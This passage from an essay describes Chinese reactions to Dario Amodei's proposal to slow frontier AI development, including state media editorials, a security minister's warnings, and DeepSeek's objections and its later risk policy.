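Amodei argued for slowing frontier development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also supported a more moderate pace. The reaction in China was mostly hostile. According to CNA, a China Daily editorial called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared them to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook".

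The charge of self-interest has some basis in what Amodei wrote. In passages Qian quotes, he says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. Many Americans told Qian that stricter export controls would make a slowdown easier to accept. But when she asked in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that it is meant to stay behind indefinitely.

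A shared slowdown would also suit the leaders better than the followers. If only American companies stopped for six months, a Chinese company six months behind could catch up, but if everyone stopped, it would still be six months behind, with less money and fewer chips for the next stage.

The dangers may still be real, and some Chinese officials clearly think they are. On the weekend of the Global Times editorial, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure. He accepted much of what American companies say about their models' abilities, but he saw the danger as coming from the United States and called for stronger Chinese defences. Global Times itself argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

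An engineer who had worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models had a more practical reason for rejecting a slowdown. According to a Nikkei Asia report cited by NDTV Profit, he doubted that advanced AI would stay open and affordable if that were left to OpenAI and Anthropic. His objection was about who would control the technology, so better evidence of danger would not answer it. He might be more willing to listen if a slowdown came with guaranteed access to the leading models, but Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to offer this to a company they accuse of copying them.

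DeepSeek rejected a slowdown but accepted other restraints. It published its risk policy less than three months after Amodei's essay. The policy's main conditions apply when DeepSeek offers a model online or publishes its weights, so the company can follow them while developing its next model as fast as its chips allow.
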